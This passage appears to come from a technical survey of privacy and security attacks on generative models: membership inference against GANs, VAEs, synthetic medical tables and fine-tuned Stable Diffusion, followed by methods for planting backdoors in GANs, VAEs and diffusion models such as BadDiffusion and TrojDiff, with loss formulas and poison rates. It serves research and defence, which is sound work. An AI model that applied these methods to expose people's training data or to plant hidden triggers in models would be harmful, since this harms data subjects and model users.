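Here L(x, G) is the distance from x to the closest image the attacker finds among those G can generate. A strongly negative result means that the victim can generate an image much closer to x than a comparable model that never trained on x can. When the attacker had the generator's weights and the victim was trained on 20,000 faces from CelebA, this calibration raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.68 for PGGAN, the GAN that produced the best faces in the study, and from 0.63 to 0.76 for a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN. When the attacker had only the generator's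 outputs, calibration raised the AUROC by at most 0.01.

These figures come from an easier version of the test, in which all pictures of a person are on the same side of the split. When Chen and colleagues split the pictures at random, the uncalibrated AUROC for PGGAN fell from 0.59 to 0.54. A random split can put one picture of a person in the training set and another among the non-members, and the model may generate images close to both.

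### Larger training sets and other defences

Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, using faces and intensive-care patients' hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. For the hospital records, they attacked WGAN-GP, another type of GAN. The table gives AUROCs without calibration.

| Victim and access | 512 items | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
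| Faces, outputs only | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| Faces, generator's weights | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 (20,000) |
| Patient records, outputs only | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 (8,192) |
| Patient records, discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 (8,192) |

Training on more data made the generator much safer to release but the discriminator only slightly safer. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern. As the training set grew, their attack on outputs weakened, while their attack on the discriminator stayed near 100% accuracy. Their evidence is weaker because they enlarged the training set within a fixed pool of candidates. Once 90% of the pool are members, guessing is right 90% of the time, so no attack can do much better.

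Hilprecht and colleagues tested attacks on VAEs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they made the training set four times as large, the Monte Carlo attack's accuracy on sets of images fell from almost 100% to 58%. The reconstruction attack still reached 98.5% on sets, but its accuracy on single images fell from 70% to 57%.

Developers who cannot get more data can make the model fit its training data less closely. One way is dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. When Hilprecht and colleagues raised the share of units switched off from a tenth to half, the success rate of the Monte Carlo attack on sets fell to 65%. The reconstruction attack still reached 86%, and the generated digits became blurrier.

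Differential privacy involved a similar trade-off. Hayes and colleagues reduced the discriminator attack to guessing at ε = 1.5, but every model with ε below 10 produced very bad images. Chen and colleagues added so little noise to PGGAN that ε exceeded 10 billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The AUROC of their strongest attack on the generator still fell from 0.68 to 0.59, while the FID rose only from 14.9 to 15.6 and training took ten times as long. A little noise can therefore weaken a particular attack with little loss of image quality, but a better attack might recover what this one missed.

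### Are VAEs more exposed than GANs?

Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that VAEs leak more than GANs, so they recommended GANs. However, their most striking numbers come from attacks with different access, since the reconstruction attack needs the VAE's encoder while the Monte Carlo attack on the GAN needs only generated pictures. Chen and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they attacked every model with the same kinds of access and every model had 20,000 training faces. The table gives AUROCs, with calibration in every row except the last.

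| What the attacker has | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAE-GAN hybrid | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choice of latent codes | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weights of the generator or decoder | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the attacker reads the GAN's discriminator or runs the reconstruction attack on the VAE. PGGAN and the VAE are similarly vulnerable in that setting and when the attacker sees only outputs. The VAE is far more vulnerable when the attacker can control the input to the image generator or inspect the generator itself. Withholding the VAE's encoder doesn't help, because the attacker can search for the best latent code instead.

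Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. A VAE's objective penalizes every training image that is reconstructed badly, so the decoder must be able to produce something close to each of them. A GAN's generator can miss some training images altogether as long as its outputs fool the discriminator. This explanation fits the results, but it also means that the attack suits VAEs particularly well, because it measures reconstruction, which VAEs are trained to do. Most of the information that a GAN stores about single images seems to be in the discriminator, which a search through the generator doesn't use.

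The evidence for a difference between GANs and VAEs is mixed when the attacker sees only a model's outputs. Hilprecht and colleagues ran the Monte Carlo attack on both. On MNIST, it identified the right set almost every time for the VAE and 75% of the time for the GAN, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was within the margin of error. They drew a million samples of small, simple images, while Chen and colleagues drew only 20,000 samples of larger, more varied ones, so Chen and colleagues' attack may have been too weak to show a difference.

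Neither study ensured that the GAN and the VAE overfit equally. On MNIST, Hilprecht and colleagues trained the GAN for 500 passes and the VAE for 300, each until it seemed finished, and interpreted the result as a sign that VAEs overfit more on the same data. Separating the effect of the design from that of overfitting would require stopping both models at the same gap in quality between training images and new ones, but there is no agreed way to measure that gap for a GAN. The safest conclusion is that publishing a VAE's decoder reveals more about membership than publishing a GAN's generator, at least for models trained like these.

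### Synthetic tables and medical records

Hospitals and statistical offices want to share data without exposing the people in it, and one approach is to train a generative model on the real table and publish only synthetic rows. The attacker then has a file of outputs and no model to query. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, designed an attack called DOMIAS for this situation. It needs a second file of real records from the same population, and its score, as *TAMIS* (2025) restates it, is a ratio of two estimated densities:

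$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\hat p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

A common kind of patient has many synthetic neighbours because there are many such patients. Dividing by the density of real records removes this effect, much as the reference model does in GAN-Leaks. The result is high where the generator produces more records than the population would justify, and a likely reason is that it has overfitted to a patient there.

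DOMIAS beat LOGAN, the Monte Carlo attack and GAN-Leaks when tested on TVAE, a VAE for tables, with California housing data. All the attacks did better when the training set was small. But DOMIAS relies on density estimates, which are hard to make for tables with many columns. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2024), in *Data Plagiarism Index*, tried DOMIAS on the Adult census data, which has 109 columns after encoding, and the density estimate never converged. They replaced the densities with the ratio of synthetic to real reference records among a record's nearest neighbours.

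The count did not reveal much either, with an AUROC of 0.504 for CTGAN, a GAN for tables, and 0.505 for TVAE, so the leak and the difference between GANs and VAEs both disappeared. The calibrated version of GAN-Leaks found nothing in these two models but reached 0.62 on a Bayesian network, a much older type of model. Ward and colleagues looked at the training records with the highest scores under a diffusion model for tables. Most described married, white, middle-aged people with high capital gains, a small and unusual group. An average close to 0.5 could hide a real risk to such people, although non-members of the same group may well score just as high.

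Membership inference attacks on synthetic medical data have also mostly performed at chance. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.502 for a VAE and CTGAN across four diseases, and at 5% FPR the attack found about 5% of members. In *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, the attack also stayed near or slightly below 0.5, but a separate measure of how strongly synthetic records concentrate near real ones reached 100% for one combination of model and dataset. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, the breast cancer dataset had too few patients to set some aside as a reference. Attacks that need one, including DOMIAS, could not run on that dataset, although overfitting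 was perhaps most likely there.

If one attack does no better than chance on a dataset, another may still succeed. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared attacks across many models and datasets and found none that was always best. They recommend combining several, since an attacker cannot know in advance which will work. *MIA-EPT* (2025) trains models on the synthetic table to predict one column from the others, then uses their errors on a candidate record as the signal of membership. It found many members at low false-positive rates on diffusion models for tables, including TabDDPM, the model type on which Ward and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.51.

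## Membership inference on small and fine-tuned diffusion models

With diffusion models, attackers can compute the denoiser's loss directly on the candidate image, so they no longer have to search for outputs close to it. A low loss suggests that the image is a member, but it may only mean that the image is easy to denoise. Most attacks since 2023 are designed to distinguish these two cases.

### Loss, SecMI and PIA

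The plain loss test computes this loss for one step t and one draw of noise. It needs a single query, but the result depends partly on the noise drawn. Two attacks from 2023, SecMI and PIA, remove this randomness.

SecMI uses DDIM steps, which add no fresh noise. The attacker moves the candidate towards noise one step at a time, using the denoiser's own predictions, until it reaches a noisy version x̃_t. The attacker then takes one more step towards noise (φ) and one step back (ψ). Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*, use the resulting error, which amounts to

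$$\|\psi_\theta(\phi_\theta(\tilde x_t)) - \tilde x_t\|^2$$

If the denoiser's predictions are consistent around the image, the two steps nearly cancel and the error is small.

PIA gets its noise from the model. The attacker submits the clean image at step 0 and takes the noise e that the denoiser predicts there. Mixing e into the image at the strength of step t gives a noisy image x′_t, and the score measures how far the denoiser's prediction for x′_t is from e:

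$$\|e - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\|$$

This takes two queries, while SecMI takes about 12.

A later variant compares the denoiser's own predictions. Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, add noise once, at a tenth of its usual strength, then denoise for a few steps and measure how far apart the five predictions are. On CIFAR-10, the method found 28.7% of members at 1% FPR, against 9.1% for SecMI and 3.4% for the plain loss. On CIFAR-100 it found 9.7%, barely more than SecMI's 9.3%, so the advantage depends heavily on the dataset.

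### Gradients and the early near-perfect scores

An attacker with the weights can also compute the gradient, which describes how training on the candidate would change each weight. For the squared error it is

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon)^\top\, \nabla_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The gradient of the loss depends on both the prediction error and how the prediction responds to each weight, so two images with the same loss can have different gradients. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in an attack called GSA. One of the paper's models has about 114 million weights, so GSA keeps only the squared length of each layer's gradient. One version, GSA₁, averages the loss over ten noise levels and computes a single gradient. GSA₂ computes a gradient at each level and then averages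 the results, which takes more compute.

GSA then uses a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the candidate image was in the training set. To train the classifier, the attacker builds shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training sets the attacker knows. An older attack, LiRA, also uses shadow models. It trains some with the candidate image and some without, then checks which group's losses on that image are more like the target model's. Pang and colleagues report that LiRA used 16 shadow models on CIFAR-10, which would take a lot of compute for a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

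The table gives results on small models. The CIFAR-100 figures come from *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Based on the batch size and step count, its training made about 4,096 passes over 25,000 images. The other figures are from Pang and colleagues, who quote LiRA's original scores and trained their own victim model on 8,000 images.

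| Attack | Dataset | Passes over the data | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 7.1% |
| PIA | CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 12.3% |
| SecMI | CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 16.5% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 5% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 | 4,080 | 99% |
| Classifier on losses | CIFAR-10 | 400 | 13.8% |
| Classifier on gradients (GSA₁) | CIFAR-10 | 400 | 99.7% |

The two classifier rows differ only in what the attacker measures, so they are good evidence that gradients carry more information than losses. LiRA's rise from 5% to 99% shows how much long training can raise a score, so we can infer little from these early figures about how exposed a large model is.

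### Adjusting for images that are hard to denoise

A single threshold treats a blank sky and a crowded street alike. Tang and colleagues instead learn a separate threshold for each image. They take images known to be non-members, measure SecMI's error on them, and train a small network to look at an image and predict a low quantile of the error, such as the value that only 1% of similar non-members would fall below. This is quantile regression. With q for the predicted threshold, ℓ for the measured error and α for the intended FPR, the network minimises

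$$(q - \ell)\,(\mathbf{1}[\ell \leq q] - \alpha)$$

For α = 1%, the training loss penalizes an error below the threshold 99 times as heavily as an error the same distance above it, so the network learns to set the threshold low. Each network classifies a candidate as a member if the candidate's error is below the threshold set for it, and the attack combines the votes of seven such networks.

On CIFAR-10, this method found 99.94% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 9.6% for a single threshold. The results on CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet were just as extreme. These results are hard to believe, because each network has only 5,666 parameters and would have to predict the error on an unseen image almost exactly from its appearance. The later comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Lian and colleagues do not include the method, so an independent replication would be more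 useful than a test on another dataset.

Lian and colleagues identify fine detail as one thing that makes an image hard to denoise. Diffusion models reproduce outlines and large areas more reliably than edges and textures. Images with a lot of fine detail therefore get high errors even when they are members. In one experiment on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, fine detail made up 60% of the signal in members that the plain loss test missed, compared with 42% in non-members that it wrongly classified as members.

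Their remedy is to filter both images before measuring the distance between them. A Fourier transform splits each image into coarse and fine patterns, the attacker reduces the fine ones to a fifth of their strength, and an inverse transform rebuilds the image, all without extra queries. On CIFAR-100, the filter raised PIA's TPR at 1% FPR from 12.3% to 23.3% and SecMI's from 16.5% to 24.3%. On a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned on COCO, it raised the plain loss test's TPR from 4.8% to 42.0%, although the AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.98.

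### Using the caption

With text-to-image models, the attacker can also adjust for difficulty by keeping the image, the noise and the step fixed and changing only the caption. Any difference in the error must then come from the text.

An attack from 2024 called CLiD compares the loss under the true caption c₀ with the loss under a reduced caption c, such as a third of the original or an empty text. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, write the gap as

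$$D(x_0, c_0; c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_0)-\varepsilon\|^2\right]$$

The gap approximates log p(x₀|c₀) − log p(x₀), the amount by which the true caption raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. Captions help with new images too, but the gap should be larger for members because training lowers the loss on their particular image-caption pairs. CLiD combines the gaps with the plain loss, either in a weighted sum or in a trained classifier, and uses 15 queries per image.

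Cha and colleagues' own attack, LoFIT, starts from the same predictions. Let r be the error under the true caption and δ the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it:

$$r = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_0) - \varepsilon, \qquad \delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_0)$$

LoFIT asks whether a tiny move from the original prediction towards the new one would lower the loss. The answer is

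$$v = \frac{\langle r, \delta\rangle}{\|\delta\|}$$

which is half the rate at which the loss changes at the start of that move. A strongly negative v means that the other caption points towards a better prediction. That should happen less often for members, because training has already brought their predictions close to the best ones available in these directions. The score is the average of v over many captions, steps and draws of noise, and a higher score suggests membership.

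The connection with CLiD follows from expanding the square:

$$\|r+\delta\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = 2\langle r,\delta\rangle + \|\delta\|^2$$

CLiD's gap thus includes the size of the change, ‖δ‖², which on its own did no better than chance on fine-tuned models, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.50. To see how this term can do harm, suppose the noise consists of only two numbers. The caption affects the first, and the second reflects fine detail that no caption describes.

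| | r | δ | Plain loss | CLiD's gap | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | (0.1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.01 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Non-member | (0.5, 0.5) | (−2, 0) | 0.50 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The member has a higher loss because it contains more detail, so the plain loss test ranks the two images wrongly. CLiD's gap also ranks the non-member as the likelier member, because the other caption changed the model's prediction for that image more. Only v ranks them correctly, since it depends on neither the second number nor the size of the change.

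### Results on fine-tuned Stable Diffusion

Cha and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion on 10,000 images from Flickr30k (captioned photographs), 2,500 from COCO and 416 captioned Pokémon pictures. Members here are the images in the fine-tuning data, whether or not the original model had also been trained on them. Equal or nearly equal numbers of non-members came from the same datasets. The table shows the better of CLiD's two versions.

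| Model and data | Plain loss, AUROC | PIA, AUROC | SecMI, AUROC | CLiD, AUROC | LoFIT, AUROC | CLiD, TPR at 1% FPR | LoFIT, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4, Flickr30k | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 6.4% | 45.4% |
| v1.4, COCO | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 7.3% | 47.8% |
| v1.4, Pokémon | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 27.2% |
| v2.1, Flickr30k | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 13.1% | 29.6% |
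| v2.1, COCO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| v2.1, Pokémon | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| XL, Flickr30k | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 21.7% | 71.9% |
| XL, COCO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| XL, Pokémon | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 12.7% | 35.1% |

The plain loss, PIA and SecMI were barely better than guessing, and none found more than 2.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. CLiD's weaker version had an AUROC as low as 0.64. LoFIT had the best results in every row, and on the XL model fine-tuned on Flickr30k it found nearly three quarters of the members with few false alarms.

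LoFIT also used far more computation, between 176 and 2,064 queries per image against CLiD's 15. When Cha and colleagues limited LoFIT to 15 queries on the v1.4 Flickr30k model, its AUROC was 0.83, still above the 0.77 of the best CLiD variant. The v1.4 comparison otherwise favors CLiD, because they chose the weight in CLiD's sum using the true membership labels. LoFIT's lead therefore seems real, although its inventors ran the comparison and no one else appears to have repeated it yet.

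LoFIT had mixed results on two fine-tuned video generators. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on CogVideoX-2b with one dataset and 0.66 with the other, and about 0.6 on Wan2.1 with either.

Like DIME, all these tests need gray-box access to the denoiser. CLiD and LoFIT also need to vary the caption, but LoFIT needs no gradients or weights. Someone who suspects that a published fine-tuned model was trained on their pictures can download it and run these tests, but a customer of a closed service cannot.

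### The effect of longer fine-tuning

The plain loss's low scores conflict with Lian and colleagues' results on the same base model, where the loss reached an AUROC of 0.88 on COCO. The amount of fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. The number of passes over the training images can be calculated from the reported steps, batch sizes and image counts.

| Fine-tuning of v1.4 | Steps | Images per step | Passes | Steps per training image | Plain loss, AUROC | CLiD, AUROC |
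|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, COCO | 150,000 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Lian and colleagues, COCO, halved | 75,000 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.64 | at least 0.93 |
| Cha and colleagues, COCO | 1,000 | 256 | 102 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Cha and colleagues, Flickr30k | 20,000 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The number of passes over the training images does not explain these scores by itself, since Cha and colleagues' COCO model was trained for more passes than Lian and colleagues' model but leaked less. The number of training steps per image fits the scores better. A step on one image adjusts the weights for that image alone, while a step on a batch of 256 averages the adjustments for many images. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise found that copying begins after a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set. However, the studies may also differ in learning rate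 and other settings, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Halving the number of fine-tuning steps protects against the simpler tests, but much less against tests that use captions. On the Flickr30k model, LoFIT with a smaller set of captions found 35% of members at a 1% false positive rate after 20,000 steps and 88% after 40,000. The plain loss remained a weak test throughout, so a developer who checked only the loss would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

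### When the original caption is missing

A photographer who suspects that a model was trained on their picture may not have the caption used in training. Cha and colleagues simulated this by using another model, BLIP-2, to caption each image. With these new captions, the AUROC of a LoFIT version that used random captions and an empty text as alternatives fell to 0.64, 0.67 and 0.62 on the three v1.4 models.

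The plain loss also depends on the caption once a model has been trained hard enough. On Lian and colleagues' COCO model, its AUROC was 0.88 with the original caption, 0.81 with a generated one and 0.64 with no text. Fine-tuning evidently teaches the model to denoise an image given its matching caption, and using different words reveals less of what the model learned.

However, the attacker does not need the exact wording of the caption. Cha and colleagues also added random numbers to the encoded BLIP-2 caption instead of swapping in other captions. This raised LoFIT's AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.90 on the same models. The random changes seem to include directions in which the model already predicts members well, even when the starting caption is unfamiliar. This method requires more access, because the attacker must be able to alter the text encoder's output before it reaches the denoiser.

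### Attacks through the starting noise

Generation starts from random noise, but in training even the noisiest images contain a trace of the original. In Stable Diffusion, about 7% of the image's amplitude remains at the last noising step, about ten times as much as in the schedule of Ho and colleagues. A model can therefore learn to use faint traces in its starting noise as hints about the image to produce.

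Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, turn this into an attack on fine-tuned models that needs only finished images:

1. The attacker downloads the public model on which the victim is based.
2. Running DDIM backwards on this public model turns the candidate image into starting noise that carries traces of it.
3. The attacker gives the victim this noise and the candidate's caption, and the victim generates an image.
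4. If the result is close enough to the candidate, the attacker calls the candidate a member.

The attack needs no shadow models, and it does not need the victim's weights because fine-tuning leaves the model's response to the traces largely unchanged. On versions of v1.4 fine-tuned on four datasets, its average AUROC was 0.85, and it found 18.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. SecMI, which queries the denoiser directly, scored 0.84 and 17.7%. The best earlier attack that worked from finished images scored 0.70 and 11.1%.

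Most of this success comes from the prepared noise. On COCO, generating from ordinary random noise and comparing the result with the candidate gave an AUROC of 0.62, while the prepared noise gave 0.90. SecMI's score on this COCO model is identical to its score in Lian and colleagues' frequency study, which suggests that both models were fine-tuned equally heavily. The attack's 0.90 should therefore not be compared with LoFIT's 0.95 on a lightly tuned model.

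An attacker who does not know the base model can still prepare the noise with a similar one. This gave an AUROC of 0.89 with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.77 with the more distant SDXL-Turbo. Not having the caption lowers the score more. On COCO, it fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when BLIP wrote the captions. The service must also let users supply the starting noise. Software for running open models allows this, but a commercial website that accepts only a prompt would block the attack.

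### Defences during fine-tuning

The standard scripts for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion already crop and flip images at random, which makes it slightly harder for the model to learn each image exactly. A stronger defence, SS_ei, checks for memorisation during training. It measures how much each word of the caption contributes to the difference between the predictions with and without the caption. If the value for an image exceeds a threshold, SS_ei leaves that image out of the current training step. The AUROCs below come from Lian and colleagues' two studies.

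| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No defence | Crops and flips | SS_ei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | Pokémon | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Plain loss with frequency filter | Pokémon | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| SecMI | Pokémon | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| PIA | Pokémon | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| SecMI | COCO | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| PIA | COCO | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Starting noise | COCO | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

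Crops and flips make little difference. SS_ei reduced SecMI to near random guessing on COCO but left it at 0.81 on Pokémon, so protection measured on one dataset may not carry over to another. On COCO, the starting-noise attack still found 18.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate with SS_ei, compared with 22.9% without it.

Neither study ran CLiD or LoFIT against SS_ei, and the outcome is hard to predict. SS_ei checks for captions that change the prediction a lot, but Cha and colleagues found that the size of this change reveals almost nothing about membership. However, every image the program skips gets less training, which should weaken any membership test.

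Lian and colleagues also designed a defence against their frequency filter. During fine-tuning, it reduces the coarse patterns in each image to 70–90% of their strength and adds noise to them. On Pokémon, the filtered loss test then found 8% of members at 1% FPR instead of 41%, but the filtered version of PIA still found 15%. They warn that altering the training images may make the model worse, but they don't measure the effect on quality. Unlike differential privacy, neither this defence nor SS_ei limits what new attacks could find.

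## Backdoors planted during training in GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

Someone who runs a model's training, or alters a finished model before passing it on, can plant a backdoor directly. On ordinary inputs the altered model must work as well as a clean one, or nobody will adopt it. On inputs that contain the trigger, it must produce the attacker's target. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, write the two aims as a single loss:

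$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{stealth}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{fidelity}}(\theta)$$

The stealth term grows as the model departs from normal behaviour on ordinary inputs. The fidelity term grows as its output on triggered inputs departs from the target, and λ sets the balance. An attacker might start from a clean generator G₀ that someone else has published and want one latent code z* to give one image x*. The terms can then be

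$$L_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}_z\|G(z) - G_0(z)\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{fidelity}} = \|G(z^*) - x^*\|^2$$

Neither term uses a training image, so this attacker needs only the published generator. In Rawat and colleagues' tests on small image GANs, the attack worked with λ, which balances the two terms, set anywhere between 1 and 100. They attributed this to the spare capacity of generators with more than two million parameters.

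### Autoencoders and GANs

*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) presented the first backdoors for autoencoders and GANs. An autoencoder takes an image as input, so the trigger can be a small coloured square added to that image. For part of the training, the attacker adds the square and trains the model to output a target image instead of reconstructing the input. When the target was one fixed picture, the models reproduced it almost perfectly. A harder target was an inverted copy of the input. With that target, the mean squared error on CelebA faces was 0.0036 for triggered images and 0.0031 for ordinary ones, the latter only 0.0004 above a clean autoencoder's.

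A GAN's generator takes only random numbers as input, so the trigger has to be in this latent code. Salem and colleagues triggered their backdoor by changing a single number in the code. They trained the generator against two equally weighted discriminators, one for normal images and one for target images. One of their GANs produced CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary codes and handwritten digits from triggered ones. Its FID on ordinary codes was 8.7, 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. A subtler backdoor made a face GAN produce only women when triggered, which an attacker could use to skew a synthetic dataset.

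BAAAN needs the training data and a full GAN training run. Rawat and colleagues compared BAAAN with three attacks of their own on a DCGAN for CIFAR-10, using a cartoon devil's face as the target. The distances in the table are squared differences between images, summed over all pixels.

| Attack | Needs training data | FID, ordinary codes | Triggered output to target | Closest of a million random outputs to target | Closest output found by search |
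|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 51.4 | – | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | yes | 54.3 | 1.0 | 337 | 0.2 |
| Two-part loss from the start (TrAIL) | yes | 53.6 | 2.3 | 857 | 0.5 |
| Retraining a clean model (ReD) | no | 51.5 | 0.003 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| Retraining with added units (ReX) | no | 51.6 | 0.003 | 1,078 | 363 |

The two attacks that start from an already trained model required the fewest resources and reduced image quality the least. They also worked on a VAE's decoder. A VAE for handwritten digits had an FID of 35.8 both before and after the attack that adds units.

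### Why random sampling misses the trigger

The obvious way to test for a backdoor is to generate many images and look for odd ones. Rawat and colleagues generated a million from each model and found none that resembled the devil's face, the attack's target. The closest image from the BAAAN model was nearer to the target than the closest from a clean model, but a defender would notice this only if they knew the target.

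Random sampling is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the latent space has so many dimensions. A generator is continuous, so codes very close to the trigger also produce something like the target, and the chance of sampling one is not exactly zero. But the trained models switch from normal pictures to the target within a tiny distance of the trigger. Even a far larger trigger region would escape discovery this way. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model with 128 latent numbers that produces the target whenever all of them are positive. A random code meets this condition with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

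Searching works better. The defender starts from a random code and adjusts it step by step to bring the output closer to a suspected target. This search recovered the target from three of the four attacked models (last column of the table). It failed on the model with added units, but the unusual pattern of zeros in that model's enlarged weight matrices revealed the attack. The search succeeded against the same attack on the VAE.

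Both checks require the weights, and the search also requires some idea of the target, such as a list of the images a company least wants its model to produce. A defender who can only request outputs has almost no chance of finding a backdoor, because an attacker could wrap a clean generator in a program that returns the target for one particular code, and random sampling would not expose it.

To see whether the attack scales, Rawat and colleagues planted a backdoor that outputs a stop sign in StyleGAN, which generates faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Planting it took less than a day, compared with about 41 days to train StyleGAN on one high-end GPU. The pixel values of ordinary faces changed by about 2%. The attack enlarged the model by 18%, which a careful buyer could notice, but the weights looked normal. Rawat and colleagues think only a search for the target image would have found this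 backdoor.

### Shifting the noising process of a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, the attacker has to teach the denoiser a second route, from marked starting noise to the target. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the main attacks into one form. For a small share of the training examples, the program replaces the usual noisy image with

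$$x_t = a(t)\,x_0 + b(t)\,\varepsilon + c(t)\,r$$

where x₀ is now the target, ε is fresh noise as before, and r is a pattern that contains the trigger. The attacks differ in the three coefficients. BadDiffusion comes from Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, and TrojDiff from Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*.

| Training | a(t) | b(t) | c(t) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
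| Normal | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 0 | none |
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t | a training image with the trigger pasted on |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1−ᾱ_t) | (1−γ)√(1−ᾱ_t) | the trigger image |

At the step where ᾱ_t is 0.25, normal training adds 0.5 times the image to 0.87 times the noise. BadDiffusion adds 0.5 times the target, 0.87 times the noise and 0.5 times r, so the trigger replaces the target as the target fades. At the last step, ᾱ_t is nearly 0, leaving r plus ordinary noise. TrojDiff ends with a blend of trigger and noise, in which γ sets the share of noise. When γ is 0.5, the starting noise has only half its normal spread, so even a simple check of the noise should reveal the trigger.

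On poisoned examples, BadDiffusion trains the network to predict the noise plus a multiple of r. When sampling starts from noise containing the trigger, each denoising step removes a little of the trigger along with the noise, until the target emerges. The attacker uses the ordinary sampling program and changes only the starting noise. TrojDiff trains its network to predict the noise alone, so the attacker must also modify the sampling program to subtract the trigger.

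Random noise is as unlikely to activate these triggers as it is to activate a GAN's. If a trigger covers 14 by 14 pixels in three colours and raises each of these 588 values by 0.5, it shifts the noise by about 12 standard deviations in the direction of the trigger. About one random draw in a billion lands at least half that far in the same direction.

### Attack success and image quality

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes over the data. The table gives their results with a grey square as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the backdoor. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the triggered output with the target and equals 1 when the two images are identical.

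| Poison rate | FID, ordinary noise | SSIM, triggered output and target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (untouched model) | 14.8 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.1 | 1.00 |

A poison rate of 5% was not enough for the fine-tuned models that Chou and colleagues tested, although they conclude that it is enough in most settings. At 5%, the SSIM lay between 0.27 and 0.65 across ten combinations of trigger and target, so the output was at best a rough likeness of the target. At 10%, it was at least 0.92 in all ten. Models trained from scratch did reproduce the target at 5%, but their image quality suffered, with an FID of about 18.

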